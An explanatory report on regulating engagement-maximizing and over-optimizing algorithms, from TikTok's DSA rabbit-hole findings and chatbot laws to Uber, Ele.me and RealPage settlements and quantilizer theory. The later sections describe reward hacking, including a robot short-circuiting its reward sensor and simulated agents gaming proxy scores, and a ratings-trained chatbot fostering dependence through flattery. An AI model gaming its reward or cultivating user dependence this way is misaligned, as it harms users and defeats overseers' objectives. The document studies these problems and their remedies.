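*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the ruling gives other states a template for regulating feeds driven by engagement. The ruling may also help a legislature go further, because if choosing to maximize engagement isn't speech, a state could try to forbid that objective directly. Ordering feeds to pursue a better objective, such as showing children "high-quality" videos, would be riskier, because deciding what is good is the kind of judgement that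 *Moody* protects.

### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including how the design of their recommenders contributes. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, but the DSA doesn't prohibit any type of feed. The European Commission enforces both duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

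The European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok three times in 2026. The first, on 6 February, concerned the app's "addictive design", meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender. The Commission objected that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It was also reportedly concerned that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission wanted the design changed. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. Findings in July dealt with the protection of minors.

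The November findings concerned the recommender itself. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that this was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. A "rabbit hole" is a long run of similar videos, each recommended because the user watched the ones before it. The Commission is worried about runs of videos on sadness, isolation and body image.

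Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One video of what somebody eats in a day is harmless, but hundreds in a row may not be, especially for a teenager with an eating disorder. Content moderation can't deal with this because the harm comes from the sequence the recommender produces, not from any single video that could be removed.

TikTok's 2025 risk report calls this problem "Concentrated Content" and describes "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the report never states how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". To an outsider, that phrase is about as vague as China's ban on the "strictest algorithm", but TikTok wrote it about its own system and presumably has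 a number behind it, since a dispersion model has to treat some run of videos as too long.

Isola's other, more damaging criticism is about TikTok's evidence. TikTok rates the remaining risk from its whole group of "online engagement" problems as medium, based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it keeps users from getting one sad video after another.

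The Commission concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work. It found that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops having an effect after a while. It based this on TikTok's internal documents and an analysis of about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but means that others can't yet judge the results.

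TikTok should have good evidence of its own. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which said the company withheld its protections against repeated harmful content from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One case can't show what the protections would have done, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much dispersion shortens the runs, which Article 35 requires TikTok to know.

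The November findings are still preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms them, other platforms with similar feeds would have reason to check theirs. Officials said they were already looking at other platforms.

### Asking users what they want

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want to see and less on signals such as how long they watch. This ought to help, because people often watch things they would not have chosen, such as car crashes.

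How much it helps depends on how closely the new metric follows the old one. Suppose that watching time and stated interest are both normally distributed across the available videos, with a correlation of ρ. If the platform picks a video that is m standard deviations above average on stated interest, then:

expected watching time = ρ·m standard deviations above average

If the platform had selected just as strictly on watching time, it would have gained the full m. The feed therefore keeps 80% of the extra watching time it used to gain if the correlation is 0.8, and 20% if it is 0.2, even though the platform no longer aims at watching time. A regulator that orders a change of metric needs to know this correlation, and the platform is the one that can measure it.

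The formula is only a rough guide, because the two metrics may be less correlated at the top of the ranking. The videos that people watch longest could include many that they regret watching, in which case the switch would do more good than the average correlation suggests. But the switch could fail for the most vulnerable users. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos, and a feed that maximizes stated interest will supply them.

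YouTube told the court in California that its recommender is already "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". If that is true, a ban on maximizing watch time might require YouTube to change very little, however many hours its users spend there.

The KIDS Act, a bill the Commission proposed in September 2026, has a similar weakness. As Martin describes it, the bill would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Under a literal reading, a platform could comply by using a score that was 99% predicted engagement and 1% survey answers. To prevent this, the final text would need a minimum weight for the other signals or a test of what the feed does.

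The DSA's existing duties are harder to avoid in this way. Isola argues that under Article 35 a measure against rabbit holes has to reduce how often and for how long users get recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. If runs of these recommendations continue after a platform changes its metric, the platform is still in breach. But because the duty is flexible, nobody outside the Commission knows how long a run may be, and a platform finds out whether it has done enough only when the Commission investigates. A more precise rule might allow no more than, say, five videos on a listed theme in any 50. That would be easy to follow and fairly easy to test, but the list of themes would always be out of date. It also would not limit the total time people spend on the app, which was the main complaint in February.

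### Chatbots and engagement as a goal

A companion chatbot has more ways to keep a user's attention than a feed does, because it writes its own material. It can flatter a lonely user, remember her birthday, or sound hurt when she says goodnight. Restricting personal data also suits these chatbots poorly, since one that remembers nothing about its user is of little use as a companion.

California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. The list explicitly included optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the other safeguards.

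Because of the condition at the end, the clause puts safety ahead of engagement when the two conflict but doesn't limit engagement otherwise. A chatbot that never encouraged self-harm and never broke another item on the list could optimize engagement without limit, and a child could spend six hours a night with it. The clause resembles the designs that treat safety as a hard constraint and then maximize the remaining objective.

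Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He supported its aim but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might effectively ban minors from using such products. The phrase "not foreseeably capable" caused much of the difficulty, because no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a given kind of sentence.

On the same day he signed a narrower law, SB 243. An earlier version of the bill required companies to prevent their chatbots from encouraging greater use and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people at slot machines. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law does require companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. A parent can check that the reminders appear on time, but a reminder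 does little for a child who doesn't want to stop.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services for comment. The draft prohibits providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Unlike AB 1064, it contains no condition about other safeguards. Any final text may differ.

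Users can become dependent on a chatbot even if nobody intended it. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to raise the share of users who rate a conversation highly. The chatbot learns to give warm, agreeable answers because they get good ratings. Lonely users come back every night, and some of them stop seeing their friends. No document at the company mentions dependence, and the engineers can truthfully say that they were aiming at satisfaction. A ban on dependence as a design goal would catch a company that wrote "increase emotional dependence" in a planning document. To apply the ban to this company, a regulator would have to treat a metric that predictably produces dependence as though dependence were the goal.

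Besides addressing the design goal, the Chinese draft would require providers to watch for signs of dependence and step in, let users leave a conversation easily, and remind anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break to pause. These duties would apply whatever metric the company used in training. The two-hour reminder is the easiest to check, but it has the same weakness as California's three-hour one. Watching for dependence is closer to the harm, but the provider would be judging how attached its own customers have become, and it earns more when they stay.

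## Limits agreed in contracts and settlements

A company that negotiates a limit can ask what it means before signing. In settlements, Uber agreed with New York on a formula for emergency fares, and the rent-software company RealPage agreed with the US Justice Department on a long list of forbidden data and features. Ele.me's agreements with its riders are vaguer. They cover the same delivery algorithms that China's 2021 guidance had tried to moderate. Courts have spent decades deciding how hard a party must try when it promises its "best" or "reasonable" efforts, and their rulings suggest how a judge would treat a promise not to "over-optimize".

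### Uber's emergency fares

Uber's app uses surge pricing, which raises fares when more people want rides than the available drivers can serve. Since the late 1970s, New York has banned sellers from charging "unconscionably excessive" prices during an "abnormal disruption of the market". In April 2014 Eric Schneiderman, then the state's attorney general, wrote that Uber might have broken this law. In July the company accepted a three-year cap, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

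The fullest account of the formula is in City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. In an emergency, Uber's prices had to stay within the normal range of the preceding 60 days, leaving out the three highest prices charged on different days. Suppose the app's highest multiples of the ordinary fare over those 60 days were:

| Day | Highest multiples |
|---|---|
| Street festival | 6.0, and 5.5 an hour later |
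| Stadium concert | 4.0 |
| Subway breakdown | 3.2 |
| Rainy Friday | 2.6 |
| The other 56 days | 2.5 or less |

The natural method is to take each day's peak and drop the top three, which are 6.0, 4.0 and 3.2. The cap is then 2.6, so a ride that normally costs $20 can cost at most $52 in a blizzard. But the Associated Press's *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014) mentions only "the three highest prices", not different days. Dropping 6.0, 5.5 and 4.0 leaves a cap of 3.2, or $64. A very literal reader of City AM's version could remove one price from each of the three days and keep the festival's 5.5, which allows $110. Uber's national policy supports the first method, since the company promised to stay below its three highest-priced non-emergency days, as VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure, Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* reports. Because these readings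 give limits from $52 to $110 for the same ride, even a formula this short needs a worked example.

If m₁ is the highest daily peak, m₂ the next highest and so on down to m₆₀, the first method gives:

cap = m₄

At least 57 of the 60 daily peaks are at or below this number, so the cap is a threshold at about the 95th percentile of past behaviour. Quantilizers use a similar threshold but choose at random among the options that pass it, whereas Uber's software could charge every rider the full cap.

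A threshold of this kind moves when ordinary behaviour changes. Four days of fourfold fares in two months would have raised Uber's emergency cap to four times the normal fare. The national policy did leave emergency days out of the count, so high fares in one storm could not raise the cap for the next. The delivery apps had no such protection when they learned from trips on which riders broke the law. In a January 2015 blizzard, the cap in New York City was 2.8 times the normal fare, according to Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. Digital Trends reported that in a later snowstorm it was 3.5 times for the cheaper UberX service and 2.8 times for Uber Black. Uber's smaller rival Lyft never charged more than three times its regular rate, a cruder limit that doesn't change with recent fares.

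The cap applied only during an "abnormal disruption", which the law defines to include severe weather, power failures, strikes and any other disruption that leads to a declared state of emergency (Washington Examiner, *Uber settles with New York AG, will comply with price gouging law*, 2014). In the later snowstorm, Uber kept the cap on until the mayor declared the emergency over, so anyone could tell when it applied. Riders couldn't check whether Uber had calculated the cap correctly, because they saw the prices of their own trips but not prices across the city over the previous 60 days. The attorney general would have needed Uber's records to check the calculation.

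Schneiderman said the agreement gave Uber clarity about how the law applied to its pricing. It turned the law's phrase "unconscionably excessive" into a numerical cap. The cap was generous, perhaps deliberately, since high fares bring drivers out in bad weather and a very low cap would have left some people without a ride.

### Ele.me's agreements with riders

Ele.me signed an agreement on algorithms and labour rules with its Shanghai riders on 25 April 2025, and a national one on 10 September. The national agreement covers more than four million riders, according to 勃潺 (2025, *征集响应万条建议、普惠超400万城市骑士 饿了么签订平台算法和劳动规则协议*). Eleven delegates from nine provinces and cities negotiated it after the company collected nearly 10,000 suggestions.

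The Shanghai agreement has 33 articles on the software that sets pay, assigns orders, estimates delivery times and plans routes. Rider and company representatives signed it in front of officials from the national, city and district trade union federations, according to 勃潺's earlier report. Ele.me's union chairman is also the secretary of its Communist Party committee, so the union is not a very independent check on the company. Li (2025) writes in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* that Shanghai's police and internet regulator were also involved in that year's changes to the algorithms.

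In the talks, riders said it was hard to pause during the lunch and dinner rush, when most of the orders come in. Restaurants objected that longer compulsory breaks would leave more cooked meals waiting for collection. The two sides settled on a reminder that lets riders choose when to rest, which is much weaker than a compulsory break.

Some of the promises are easy to check. Ele.me agreed to show on the order screen how it calculates each delivery fee, including distance, time of day and difficulty, so a rider can compare the rule with what he receives. The national agreement also guarantees freelance riders at least the local minimum hourly wage, counting subsidies and bonuses, as long as they provide "normal" labour. Checking this guarantee requires a definition of whether waiting counts as work. A rider who is logged in for three hours, spends two of them on deliveries and earns 50 yuan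 makes 25 yuan per hour of delivering but under 17 per hour logged in. If the local minimum is 20, the platform has kept its promise only if waiting doesn't count.

Other promises are nearly impossible to check. Ele.me agreed to give traffic controls, weather warnings and roadworks a higher weight in the software that assigns orders. Raising a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 would satisfy that wording, and no rider could tell. The Shanghai agreement also promises a "backstop" threshold for the delivery speed that the software assumes, but 勃潺 gives no figure for it. The national standard's figure of 15 km/h came eight months later, in December. Neither agreement is reported to limit how many orders a rider may carry. In September, the company told riders that it was still improving its matching of orders along the same route, and that it already combined over 90% of them.

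Ele.me also promised to phase out fines for lateness, and by December scores had replaced them in dozens of cities. A Shanghai rider told Li that he was seeing fewer fines among newcomers and that the app no longer routed him against traffic. He is a team leader, though, and the company gives team leaders a full insurance subsidy. Li reports fewer accidents and traffic violations since the changes but gives no figures. Neither Li nor 勃潺 mentions an outside inspector or a penalty if the company breaks its promises.

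### RealPage's rent software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its software used private data from competing landlords and helped them raise rents together. Prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

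The two sides filed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it the following May, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The terms, set out in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), treat the training of the software's models separately from its daily use:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public information such as advertised rents, but generally not private data from other owners' buildings.
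- When RealPage trains its models, it may use other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.
- The three existing models may not learn geographic effects narrower than a state, and any other model must work at national level.

Under one exception, a new building without two years of history may use another owner's private data, but only from a different metropolitan area.

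The settlement also deals with features that favoured higher rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software had a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both based on competitors' rents. If similar flats nearby rented for $1,800 to $2,200, the software could recommend $2,310, which is 5% above the range, but nothing below $1,800. RealPage must now let landlords allow recommendations the same percentage below the range, here down to $1,710. It may not artificially reduce the number of flats a landlord aims to let, because a lower target can raise the recommended rent. It also may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one.

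None of these terms limits how hard the software searches for the most profitable rent. The data limits only reduce the information it can use, as the New York and California rules on children's feeds do. That remedy suits this case better because the alleged harm came from the shared data. A landlord who sets a high rent without knowing competitors' private figures risks losing tenants to the building next door, so competition can keep the rent down even though the software doesn't. Competition is less effective where most landlords on a street use the same software and respond to the same advertised rents, which the settlement still permits.

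The settlement is strongest on compliance. The Justice Department chooses a monitor, the court appoints them and RealPage pays. The monitor can read the source code, obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models and interview its staff. RealPage's general counsel must also certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The monitor's reports go to the government and generally stay confidential, so tenants generally can't use them to check whether the software still uses their neighbours' leases. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, while the judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it early.

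Some critics think the terms don't go far enough, and the department had to defend them in court against a group that favours tougher antitrust enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Several states are still pursuing their own claims and deny that the federal deal has made them pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters separately won a settlement of nearly $360 million, which a court had approved by early November (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

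### "Best efforts" and "reasonable efforts"

Negotiators who can't agree on a number often settle for a qualifying word such as "reasonable". Business contracts commonly include promises to use "best efforts", "reasonable best efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts", and many lawyers believe these phrases form a scale from most to least demanding.

Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have mostly declined to apply such a scale. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017), a dispute over a failed pipeline merger, the contract used both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts". The state's Supreme Court read both as a duty to "take all reasonable steps", and Skadden's *‘Reasonable Efforts’ Clauses in Delaware* (2018) notes that it did not distinguish between them. A year later, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*, a case about the sale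 of a drug company, Vice Chancellor Laster discussed the scale that deal lawyers have in mind, then followed the Supreme Court's approach.

English courts, which usually deal with the word "endeavours", do distinguish "reasonable endeavours" from "best endeavours". In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the High Court suggested that the first probably requires a party to take one reasonable course, while the second requires it to take all of them. The court thought "all reasonable endeavours" probably meant the same as "best endeavours". In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), an airport had promised its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost flights, and the Court of Appeal held that it had to handle flights outside its normal hours even though it lost money on them.

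An efforts clause is much more exact when it names a standard for comparison. Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical-robot company Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion and agreed to pay more if the robots reached certain milestones. The contract required "commercially reasonable efforts", measured against Johnson & Johnson's usual practice for its own "priority" medical devices. The judge could therefore compare the company's conduct with that practice, and she found that it had fallen short. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of her ruling in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

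The Supreme Court did reverse one part of the decision, concerning a duty that the trial judge had read into the contract (Mayer Brown, *Delaware Law Alert*, 2026). One milestone depended on a particular type of regulatory approval. When the regulator later required a different type, the trial judge held that the company must pursue that one instead. The Supreme Court would not rewrite the milestone for parties who could have provided for the change themselves. A limit on software could become obsolete in the same way if it names one training method or one metric.

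All these clauses set a minimum on effort, whereas a promise not to over-optimize would set a maximum. Perhaps the closest precedent is *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), from the federal appeals court in New York. The brewer Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high, because the seller earned a royalty on every barrel. A new owner then cut Ballantine's advertising to improve Falstaff's profits, and sales collapsed. The court said Falstaff didn't have to ruin itself for Ballantine, but couldn't pursue profit without fair consideration for the brand's sales. In effect, the promise limited how far Falstaff could optimize for profit, and it worked because the contract specified that Falstaff also had to protect Ballantine's sales.

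A clause that only bans over-optimizing doesn't specify a limit. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to schedule its operating theatres with software, under a contract that forbids the firm to "over-optimize". The share of hours in use rises from 80% to 97%. Now one long operation delays all the others, and nurses send patients home at nine in the evening without their operations. The hospital sues, and the firm replies that it was paid to fill the theatres. A Delaware judge would probably ask whether the firm had acted reasonably. The judge would probably ask the same if the contract had said "optimize moderately" or "avoid the strictest schedule", so milder wording would help the hospital very little.

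It would do better to write that the software may not book any theatre for more than 88% of its opening hours, or that the cancellation rate may not exceed the rate in the year before the software was introduced. The second limit is based on past behaviour, as Uber's cap was, and it protects patients directly, as the promise about Ballantine's sales protected the seller.

Precision also affects what a court can do about a breach. RealPage agreed that a judge may hold it in contempt for violating any term "stated specifically and in reasonable detail", even if the term isn't perfectly clear. The rule that private data must be at least 12 months old meets that test, but a ban on "over-optimizing" rents almost certainly would not.

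## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the good options

A quantilizer picks at random among the options that score well. Its limit is based on ordinary behaviour, as Uber's emergency cap was. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. Her opening example, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, is a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

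### The sampling rule

The designer of a quantilizer supplies three things:

- a base distribution D, which gives the probability that ordinary, trusted behaviour would produce each option
- a score U, which is the system's objective and usually a proxy
- a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1

The system ranks the options by expected score. It works down from the top, adding up their probabilities under D, and stops when the total reaches q. Then it picks one of these options at random, in proportion to D. If Q(a) is the chance that it picks option a, then:

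- Q(a) = D(a)/q if a lies wholly inside the top fraction
- Q(a) = whatever probability is left over if a lies on the boundary
- Q(a) = 0 if a lies below the boundary

Suppose a dispatcher has four ways of arranging the lunchtime deliveries and uses them 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% of the time. The rarer the plan, the higher the software scores it. With q = 0.1, the software chooses only from the top-scoring tenth. The first plan makes up half of that tenth, so its chance is 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The second plan fills the rest and gets the other 50%, and the software never picks the last two.

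The "top tenth" here means a tenth of ordinary behaviour, not a tenth of all possible options. A computer might generate a million strange schedules that outscore every human one, but together they make up almost none of the top tenth if dispatchers would almost never write any of them. With q = 1, the system imitates D. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among options D might produce.

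### The cost bound

Since the rule divides by q, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. If ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden cost of k, then:

expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·c(a)/q = k/q

So the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which options are harmful.

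Suppose a platform collects delivery schedules from careful human dispatchers, and one schedule in 10,000 is disastrous because it sends a rider through an underpass that floods in heavy rain. The underpass is quick because nobody else uses it in the rain, so this schedule gets the best score and a maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 1,000 of every 10,000 schedules, so it chooses the disastrous one at most once in 1,000 times. If that schedule had scored outside the best 1,000, the quantilizer would never have chosen it.

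A risk of one in 1,000 may still be too high. A platform that issues 1,000 schedules a day would go from a disaster every ten days to one a day. The bound is also useless against common harms. If riders run a red light on 20% of the trips in D, then at q = 0.1 the bound is 200%, which rules out nothing. Those trips are faster than the others, so they would be overrepresented in the top tenth. If the Chinese platforms had quantilized over their own trip records in 2019, they would have selected for riders who broke traffic law. The guarantee is useful only if the dispatchers in the example are careful.

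### Planning for an adversary

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under the pessimistic assumption that an adversary sees the system's strategy and can put hidden costs on any options, as long as the average cost under D is at most k.

This follows because if a strategy picks some schedule 50 times as often as the dispatchers do, the adversary can put the whole budget on that schedule and make the expected cost 50k. So to keep the worst case to k/q, a strategy can't pick any option more than 1/q times as often as the dispatchers do. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected score by picking the top-scoring options as often as allowed and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

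A strategy that might choose an option outside D has no limit on its losses, because the adversary can make that option arbitrarily harmful without changing the average under D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this rules out some designs that look cautious. For example, a system that adds a bonus for typical behaviour to the score and then maximizes the sum still settles on a single option, and where options vary continuously, as speeds do, any single option has a probability of zero under D.

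A strong search behaves rather like an adversary, even though nobody hides floods from a scheduling program on purpose. It looks for the option with the best score, and an option scores better than it should when the score misses its harm. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) compare the random choice to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a method that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Programmers shuffle the list so that no particular input can reliably make the sorting slow. The researchers add that choosing at random would gain nothing if errors in the reward were themselves scattered at random.

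A designer who knew that the score was nearly right for every policy wouldn't need a quantilizer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the score is never off by more than ε for any available policy, the top-scoring policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The paper adds that an error which looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization finds. With a quantilizer, the designer needs to know only the average error under D, which testers can estimate from ordinary cases.

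### Several choices in a row

The bound covers a single draw. Suppose the software makes three separate decisions about one rider's evening: whether to give him a long trip, whether to add a fourth order to his bag, and whether to offer him another hour of work. Each is ordinary in itself. Careful dispatchers might do all three to the same tired rider on one evening in 10,000. If the software quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1, each may become ten times as likely, so the combination may become

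10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

times as likely, which means one evening in ten. For T separate steps the factor is (1/q)ᵀ.

This matters only when harm depends on the combination. If each of three trips carries its own small risk of a fall, choosing each trip separately raises each risk, and therefore the total, at most tenfold. An engineer who knows that the harms are of this kind can safely let the software choose step by step. But this is hard to know, because testers tend to miss harms that come from combinations.

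Drawing the whole evening's plan at once brings the factor back to ten, but a fixed plan can't respond to rain or a cancelled order. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests working out the probabilities for whole plans, drawing the first action from them, and then drawing each later action given the ones before it. The complete plan then stays within the limit even though the software builds it one action at a time. Gillen thinks programmers could write such a planner by hand for low to medium levels of optimization, but that more useful levels might require a learned one.

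Another remedy is to divide the allowance among the steps. To keep the overall factor at ten over three separate steps, each step needs a q of about 0.46. Over 100 steps, q has to be about 0.98, so the software would reject only the worst 2% of options each time and would hardly be optimizing.

### A robot in the shower

Everitt and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a system learns from a reward signal that is false in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Their quantilizing robot visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a reward reading of at least δ and stays there.

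Let f be the fraction of states with false readings. The analysis assumes that good states are plentiful, so that, for example, at least half of them are worth at least half the maximum reward. Then at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states passes the threshold, and the robot's average true reward is at least:

δ·(1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √f. If one state in 1,000 has a false reading, the threshold δ is about 0.97, and the robot falls short of the best possible reward by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that under the same conditions, two ordinary kinds of learner can fall short by nearly 1, including one that tries to correct for false readings. The comparison somewhat favors quantilizing because it lets the robot stay in any state it chooses, which the researchers say is typically impossible outside toy problems.

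It also matters what the robot samples. If it picked at random among high-scoring policies (complete ways of behaving), it might find hundreds that reach the shower by different routes and only a few that earn their reward elsewhere, so the random draw would only change its route to the shower. Adding some random actions to a maximizer can fail for the same reason. The general version of Everitt and colleagues' method therefore has to ensure that the policies it samples get their reward from different states. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour would deal with this example more easily. If people would rarely take any of the routes to the shower, the robot would be unlikely to draw one, however many there were.

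### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 by altering the rewards in three existing simulations. In each, the software received a proxy score and human demonstrations, but Carey judged it by a different, true score.

| Simulation | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | How quickly it finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
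| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | How far the ankle leans forward | How long it keeps going, plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, which ranged from a half to a hundredth. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and another system to maximize the proxy.

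The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true score in all three simulations, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. Quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on the imitator in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The theory would have predicted the best result in Video Pinball, not Hopper. Video Pinball was the only one of the three where the cost bound applied, because its hidden reward could never rise above zero. Hopper had no such guarantee, but in the human demonstrations a forward lean was correlated with good performance, so selecting for the lean also selected better runs.

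Too little data may partly explain the disappointing result, since the top hundredth of 380 pinball games is fewer than four games, compared with about 38 runs in Hopper. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so its performance can fall below the guarantee. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units each, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about large modern models. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design somebody could build.

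### Benefits the score leaves out

The k/q bound assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey showed that the bound no longer holds when the score can also leave out benefits of unlimited size.

Suppose the dispatchers use two plans equally often. Plan A is fast, but it exhausts the riders and does 1,000 units of hidden harm. Plan B is slower because it sends tired riders home early, which does 1,000 units of hidden good. The hidden effects average out to zero, so the dispatchers' behaviour looks harmless. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops plan B for being slow and uses plan A every time, which does 1,000 units of hidden harm. If both numbers were a million, the dispatchers' average would still be zero but the quantilizer would do a million units of harm, so the average puts no bound on the quantilizer's harm.

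If no option can have more than c units of hidden benefit, a weaker guarantee survives:

expected hidden loss ≤ k/q + c·(1 − q)/q

At q = 0.1 this is 10k + 9c, so each unit of possible unseen benefit adds nine units to the worst case. If that benefit has no upper limit, only exact imitation of D still has a guarantee. Carey also looked at the opposite case, where hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. The best guarantee then comes from either plain imitation or outright maximizing, never from a quantilizer between the two.

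How much this matters depends on the job. Choosing a route across town probably has few large hidden benefits, so a modest c seems reasonable. Hospital staff do much good that nobody records, and a quantilizer that selects for bed turnover could remove it. Taylor knew of a version of this problem. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

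### Where the base distribution comes from

The most common objection to quantilizers is that nobody has a trusted base distribution. Gillen proposes training a model to imitate people, or using any set of policies whose results people can evaluate. This is reasonable for tasks with many good records, but the rare cases, which matter most, are also the hardest to learn.

If a sample of n schedules contains no disasters, a statistical rule of thumb is that one can be about 95% confident the true rate is below 3/n. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the platform needs 30,000 schedules without a disaster. A set the size of Carey's largest, with 3,835 examples, would support only about one in 1,280, and at q = 0.1 the guarantee would weaken to about one in 128.

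An imitator also makes mistakes that no person would make. If the model produces a nonsensical schedule once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer may use one once in 100 times. The bound limits how far the quantilizer departs from the model, but not how far the model departs from the people it imitates.

A designer could avoid imitation by treating all options as equally likely, but then strange options would be treated as no less likely than ordinary ones. The theorems on power-seeking in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers that use this uniform distribution.

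A base distribution can also be too close to human behavior. If a dispatcher would write a brilliant plan only once in a billion tries, the quantilizer will hardly ever find it unless q is around one in a billion, and at that setting harms may also become a billion times as likely.

A good base distribution can become unsafe if the company keeps updating it with the quantilizer's output. Suppose the platform quantilizes over its dispatchers' schedules this year with q = 0.1, and next year uses the software's schedules as the new base. Harms can then be up to 100 times as likely as they were under the dispatchers, and up to 1,000 times as likely the year after. Deadlines in China's delivery apps tightened through the same kind of feedback loop. A quantilizer needs a base that stays fixed or that the company rebuilds from independent human work.

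### A maximizer with short plans

A 2021 post listed on LessWrong's page equates a quantilizer with a maximizer whose output is limited. It assumes a base distribution that favours plans with short descriptions, roughly as if someone fed random bits to a computer. A particular plan of n bits then has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. Plans at least as good as the best n-bit plan make up at least that share of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ will do at least as well as that plan.

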